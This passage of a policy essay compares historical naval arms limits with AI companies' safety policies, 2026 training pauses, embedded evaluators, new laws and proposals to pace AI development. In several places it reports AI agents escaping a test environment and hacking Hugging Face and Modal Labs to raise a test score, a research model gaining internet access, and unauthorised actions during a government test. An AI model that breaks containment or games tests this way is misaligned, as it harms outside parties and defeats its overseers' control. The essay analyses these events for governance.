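1. The parties can count something that the dangerous capability depends on and that nothing else can easily replace. Battleships met this test in 1922, while soldiers did not in 1899, because railways and reservists could make up for them. With another technology, the thing to count may be a scarce material, machine or facility needed to produce it. Competition is likely to move to whatever the limit leaves out, as it did to cruisers.
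2. Cheating takes longer than detecting it and responding. A secret battleship would have needed years of work, and Argentina and Chile gained extra time by requiring notice. A technology that a country can copy or deploy in days would need much closer inspection than any navy accepted.
3. The weaker side can feel safe at the level the limit allows. Japan could in 1922, because of the promise about bases. Tirpitz could not accept a pause that kept Britain ahead, since his whole plan was to narrow the gap.
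4. The parties have settled the quarrel behind the weapons, or settle it in the same negotiation. Argentina and Chile did this with their border. Haldane and the Germans tried to trade ships for neutrality and could not agree on what Britain would do if France were at war.
5. The agreement includes everyone whose building could upset it. Brazil's dreadnoughts put pressure on Argentina and Chile, and the exemption for Canadian ships weakened Churchill's offer.
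6. Those with the power to block an agreement would rather stop than continue. The governments at Washington wanted to save money, and Hughes was ready to give up ships first. In Berlin the chancellor wanted a deal, but Tirpitz had the Kaiser's support.

Rules on the use of weapons depend less on counting weapons than on what a side gains by breaking the rules. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poisonous gases in war however an army delivered them, closing the loophole about projectiles. Italy had ratified the protocol, but its forces still used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which could not reply in kind. In the Second World War Germany and its main European enemies all held large stocks of gas and kept producing it throughout the war, but they never used it against each other on the battlefield, largely because each expected retaliation.

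## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

No treaty limits the AI race, so the nearest equivalents to the previous century's arms limits are the rules AI companies write for themselves. The most detailed is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where "scaling" means training larger models with more data and computing power. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times, so its versions show how one promise of restraint changed as the competition sped up.

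### The promise of 2023

Under the policy, if a model reached a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed stronger safeguards before it could go on training or releasing such models. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 added better defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away.

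Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risks acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company promised to pause. The commitment was unilateral, but the policy let Anthropic relax it. The 2023 text allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. Under a footnote added in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The company could also amend the whole policy with its board's approval.

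The promise did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model under ASL-3. This involved classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them and that it met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. This is accurate for OpenAI, which followed in December 2023, but slightly understates the delay for Google DeepMind, which followed in May 2024.

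### Revisions as the thresholds came closer

Anthropic altered several requirements shortly before they would have applied. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it exempted ASL-3 security from having to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it activated ASL-3. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, including the requirements attached to that threshold.

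Anthropic gave reasons for these changes. It argued, for example, that ASL-3 addressed dangers from large numbers of users, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to those dangers. It also sometimes did more than the policy required. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold that required one. A review of the policy's first year had found only small lapses, such as a round of tests that finished three days late, but Anthropic responded in part by doubling the interval between tests to six months.

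None of this proves bad faith, and a policy about unfamiliar technology has to change as people learn. Still, the timing is consistent with the pressure companies face to loosen unilateral commitments once those commitments start to restrict them.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic will promote the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarises both lists from version 3.4 of July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

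| If AI systems can ... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, with much stronger security |
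| commit sabotage from inside companies or governments that rely on them | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and safeguards, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that covers states, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

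The two lists differ most for automated research. A developer that followed the recommendation would have to show that no insider, including its chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is a list of tasks that the company could finish without finding out whether its models are safe. For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard anyway. For automated research, it says only that it expects to lead the industry in reducing risks.

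Version 3.0 also added duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models' dangers and explains why their benefits justify them. If it argues that its models add little to the danger because rivals' models are just as risky, it must describe the competition and get explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members hold no stake in the company. It must also keep a public list of safety goals and grade itself on them. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic had promised that this system would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty.

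### When Anthropic promises to delay

The promise to pause remains only in an appendix about competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress is at least twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

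Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. First, if it has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor has a better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

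If Anthropic and two rivals were all within a few months of automating AI research, and one rival were careless, Anthropic's commitments would not require any delay, because it would have no secure lead and not every competitor would be safe. This is probably the most likely situation, since American companies have seldom been more than a few months apart. It also worried Armstrong and colleagues, who found in their model that an AI race is most dangerous when the teams are close and know it.

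The standard of proof also makes delay less likely. Because the commitments require clear or strong evidence, Anthropic is free to continue when it is in doubt about a rival. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Churchill's proposed naval holiday depended on a condition that Germany could meet alone and that both governments could check. By contrast, one careless company can keep Anthropic's condition from being met, and much of the evidence is hidden inside rival laboratories.

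Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in these situations. In version 3.1, issued that April, the company clarified that it could also pause in others, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so. The policy leaves those decisions to whoever is running the company at the time.

### The charge of a broken promise

*Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the magazine he worried that danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold was supposed to set off that alarm.

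Anthropic's main defence is that overall risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, the US government had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and said it would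 probably require government help.

Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intent. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it would not keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

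The critics are right that Anthropic had promised to hold its own models to a fixed safety standard and withdrew that promise because of a situation that, in its own words, "has not yet arisen". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team's promise of full safety reduces the danger even if its rival promises nothing, but only if the promise is binding and the rival believes it. This weakens the defence that an unmatched promise achieves little. However, Anthropic could amend its policy whenever its board agreed, so the promise was not binding and rivals had little reason to relax. The old promise probably had most of its effect inside Anthropic, where it made safeguards a condition for launching a model. Version 3.0 keeps that condition for the protections the company already has, but drops it for the hardest cases.

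### An early test of the new rules

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was close to the threshold for automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined the company's private data and estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

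In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, concluded from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share sale that month, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI, cites a claim that the filing soon changed to "has met", but this is weak evidence for such an important change.

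Whichever date is right, crossing the threshold at which AI starts to speed up its own development has mostly procedural consequences under the policy. Once Anthropic judges that it has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report that it heavily redacts, and it must do the security work, record-keeping and tests in its own plan. It must delay only if it has a secure lead or all its competitors have shown that they are safe, so the rule does not require a slowdown in a close race.

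### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals also make some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 sets fewer conditions. It recommends some precautions for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

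OpenAI's clause depends on a public event, the release of a rival's system, which is easier to observe than a rival's safety work. But one company's use of such a clause can trigger another's. If a developer released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could loosen its requirements, and Google DeepMind could cite the weaker safeguards elsewhere in the industry as a reason to do the same. The condition for Anthropic's promise to match its competitors would then no longer hold. Each company could follow its own policy while standards fell across the industry. The developer that released the dangerous model would not have to be a leading company or even have a safety policy.

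OpenAI's 2025 framework also contained a firmer rule about pace. The company would halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities, its highest category, until it had specified adequate safeguards. By December 2026 OpenAI had given that rating to two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for their skill at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models, with safeguards off, took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which shows that even the highest danger rating need not keep a model off the market. The launch may not have broken the rule, because OpenAI had announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules and because the company itself decides which safeguards are adequate.

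### The Seoul commitments

The companies came closest to an agreement in May 2024, when sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to specify which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

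By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a safety framework, by METR's count. xAI had published only a draft, in which it promised a final version within three months. It released the final version in August, after releasing its Grok 4 model. Google had a framework, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 several weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its commitments.

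The Seoul commitments set a specific deadline for publishing frameworks, so outsiders could see who missed it, and this probably led several companies to write their first framework sooner. The promise not to develop an intolerably dangerous model is much harder to test. Each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached it, and the signatories did not provide for inspections or penalties. No company appears to have cited the commitments as its reason for withholding a model.

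### The pauses and restricted releases of 2026

Companies held models back in 2026, sometimes to their own disadvantage. The table lists the main cases in which a developer chose to delay a release.

| Announced | Company | What it delayed | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of models as strong as Claude Mythos Preview | About two months | A leap in hacking ability |
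| August | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks | Its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test |
| Around the start of September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one of them unauthorised actions by a model during a British government test |
| Autumn | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | 11 days, from 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access |
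| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident; a higher standard of security and alignment |

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, since none of its thresholds concerns hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales of an unusually strong product. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

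It is hard to say whether rivals followed this example, because the American government soon intervened. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, after a longer absence than either of OpenAI's pauses. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes both interventions.

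OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal such a pause, a few weeks after OpenAI. Both companies blamed the accidents on parts of their reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error using rewards. Both also built systems that stop a task when a model appears to be doing something dangerous. OpenAI went further after its second pause, and says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its strongest models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

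These pauses are evidence against the claim that no company will stop while its rivals continue. But neither company had promised to match the other, and two similar accidents are enough to explain why they paused within weeks of each other. Both were also preparing to go public, and Nolan writes that they seemed to be competing to look responsible without losing customers to a stronger model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

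Anthropic's delay of model training in November is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants companies to go slowly enough to steer safely. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

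Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months, six weeks is about half of it. The delay looks even larger if progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates, because six weeks of progress now equals about twelve weeks at the earlier rate. But the delay covers one stage of one model's training, and the company can keep improving and using the models it has already trained.

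Outsiders cannot easily tell how much work the delay displaced. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there asked whether Anthropic had just finished training a group of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably reveal it if the pause were a sham. The announcement did not visibly hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% that day, but the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved them.

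Amodei also made a new promise, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make future models more capable. The wait is experimental and short, and researchers can keep using the previous model during it. But unlike the delays in the appendix on competitors, it does not depend on what rivals do.

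### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members much the same access to its offices and systems as its own employees have. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can demand narrow redactions. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. This is the clearest case from 2026 of a rival quickly following Anthropic's example, and it fits Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers.

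The evaluators have already reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, which the company might have preferred to keep private. But competition limits what they can publish. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, and releasing the evidence could have sped up the race. The redactions also mean that the public has to take METR's word for much of the case.

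The companies have still accepted more scrutiny than the great powers did at The Hague in 1899. This scrutiny has barely slowed them, because the evaluators have no power to stop a training run or a release. But the evaluators could make promises about pace more credible by confirming that a company had stopped.

### Voluntary promises that became law

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within fifteen days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. But each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

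The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and the legislature had agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore delay a release in one of the world's largest markets, but it may have less control over what happens inside a laboratory. *EU investigates OpenAI and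 Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), in The Next Web, mentions lawyers who argue that the Act's research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models beyond its reach.

Anthropic counts these laws among the successes of its original policy, which it had hoped would inform legislation. Lawmakers adopted the idea of published frameworks, which companies had first tried voluntarily, but left the promise to pause out of the American state laws. The laws apply to every large developer in their territory, so they put no single company at a disadvantage there, and they mainly require paperwork and disclosure.

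### Which commitments governed pace

The commitments that companies kept, copied or saw turned into law mostly govern how they develop AI rather than how fast. They include screening requests about weapons, safety frameworks, Risk Reports, incident reporting and outside evaluation. A company can adopt all of these without falling behind its competitors, and some help it recruit staff or reassure customers. These commitments may still prevent disasters. For example, a classifier that blocks instructions for making a biological weapon is useful however soon the next model arrives.

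The written commitments about pace were weaker. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause and kept a promise to delay under conditions that are unlikely in a close race. OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed themselves to reconsider their safeguards in response to rivals, and the Seoul signatories each set their own limit. Anthropic's new 14-day wait is the main exception. The delays in 2026 came instead from executives reacting to accidents or deciding to be more careful, and in one case from the American government.

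This supports Amodei's race to the top more on safeguards than on speed. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals then copy both the good practices and the pursuit of superintelligence, and that this is a bad tradeoff if the practices are inadequate. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is consistent with this worry. But the estimate cannot show how fast the company would have moved without its commitments, and at least some of the work Anthropic postponed in November would otherwise have begun by now.

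## Proposals of 2026 to slow AI development jointly

The rules AI companies set for themselves did little to control the pace of development. During 2026, employees and executives of those companies began asking governments for limits that would apply to every leading developer at once. By early December, most of the industry's leaders had publicly endorsed the idea, but the United States still had no law limiting how fast AI could be developed.

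### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying in reaction, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier".

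The letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic also signed, and that the company endorsed the letter.

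The American think tank IFP divides the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. Someone could accept all three and still oppose a slowdown today. That made the letter easy to sign, and the signatures are weak evidence that the signatories' employers would accept a limit. The request was still sensible, because a government that waited for an emergency before working out how to check compliance would probably be too late.

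### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further on 12 September. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, points out that in January Amodei had still argued that slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now wanted a slower pace because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown a group of agents attacking targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

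Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, with different conditions attached.

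1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
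3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, and could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

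Amodei describes this waiting period as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It would give evaluators time to find problems in one model before that model helped to build the next. But two forecasts suggest that the delay would be modest, because researchers could continue to work with the previous model. They are Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and Gould and Bostock's (2026) *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table shows how much later each milestone would arrive.

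| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both forecasts rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, the proposed wait would gain about a third of Amodei's first extra year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of training in November delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

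Some critics consider the whole approach too timid. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the sequel, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Lifland supports most of the proposed law but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an agreement with Beijing.

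### The response of rivals and governments

*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all backed the September essay on the day it appeared. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, but his reply contained no limit on speed.

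The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It covers how the companies supervise their work, but they still set their own pace. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

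Trump's position follows from his belief that whoever wins AI wins. He expects the technology to surpass the Industrial Revolution, and on the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" it. If he is right about what is at stake between countries, each month of delay has a downside that safety campaigners tend to leave out. The companies may also know better than officials which precautions work. His position is weakest on loss of control, because a country gains nothing by reaching superintelligence first if it cannot control it.

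*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry obtaining rules that serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford audits, licensed testers and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. However, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company that mainly wanted comfortable rules would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

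Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Members of the Congress elected in November have shown interest in strict regulation. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

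Britain made a separate proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the countries that matter most would take part in the talks. But the compact, as announced, resembles the rules of war agreed at The Hague more than a limit on armaments, because a country could disclose its incidents and admit inspectors while developing AI as fast as it could.

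### American and Chinese contacts in the autumn

Amodei's third step depended on talks between Washington and Beijing, which took place but had confusing results. Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September, and the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote to the November essay. Yet on 2 October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down appeals for cooperation despite the progress at the summit. In November Trump announced "joint guardrails", but neither government has published anything that amounts to an agreement to limit the pace of AI.

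The hotline could still be valuable if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials would need a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The inquiry after the Dogger Bank incident similarly gave Britain and Russia an alternative to war. IFP wants Washington to go beyond the hotline and use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify limits.

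Opponents of a slowdown reply that China would promise restraint and then overtake America. Amodei answers that America has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and can preserve it by tightening controls on chips. He supports three bills to do this, which Mowshowitz identifies as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Lifland would pause first, partly to convince Beijing that America is serious, and then negotiate hard. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume at the slowest speed that kept them ahead.

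A temporary pause would test Chinese intentions with limited sacrifice, but the result would be hard to interpret. Even if the Chinese government were willing to stop, it would need time to agree on terms, and Chinese companies that were catching up would probably continue in the meantime. An American government could mistake that delay for a refusal.

### What inspectors could count

Naval limits worked best when governments could count something scarce that the dangerous capability depended on. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them. Inspectors could record new chips as they left the factory and check later that they were where their owners said. Chips already sold would be harder to trace, especially smuggled ones.

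Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but the images cannot show what the chips inside are doing. The same machines can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, so a limit on data centres would restrict ordinary commerce along with dangerous research.

A limit on training runs would be more precise. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need more than three years, roughly as long as a navy needed to build a battleship in secret, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding the site in that time.

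The comparison with battleships fails when training methods improve. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the 10,000 hidden chips could do it in 116 days. Governments would have to agree repeatedly to lower a limit on operations for it to keep the same effect. A spy could also steal a finished model's weights in hours, even if the developer took months to train it.

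The waiting period is the hardest of these limits to check from outside. A company that used a new model for research on the thirteenth day instead of the fifteenth would draw the same power from the same building, so someone would have to read its internal records to detect the breach. This is why Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, a step he calls the key to verifying any commitment about pace.

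Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research than let officials decide when a model's safeguards are good enough. A cap would set a numerical limit, so officials would not have to make a contested judgement about risk. It would require inspectors inside the companies, because a developer could disguise an experiment as work for customers. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block dangerous training, since it would otherwise have to trust each company to judge its own activities.

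Inspection within one country is feasible. The American government could compel a handful of companies to admit evaluators and could prosecute anyone who lied to them. Inspection between the United States and China would be harder, because each would have to show the other's inspectors some of its most valuable secrets. Anthropic already withholds some of METR's evidence from publication in case it helps other developers, and would be even less willing to show it to a Chinese official. Equipment could reduce this problem by confirming a few agreed facts, such as the number of chips in use, without revealing the work, but both governments would have to trust it.

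### What each side would want in return

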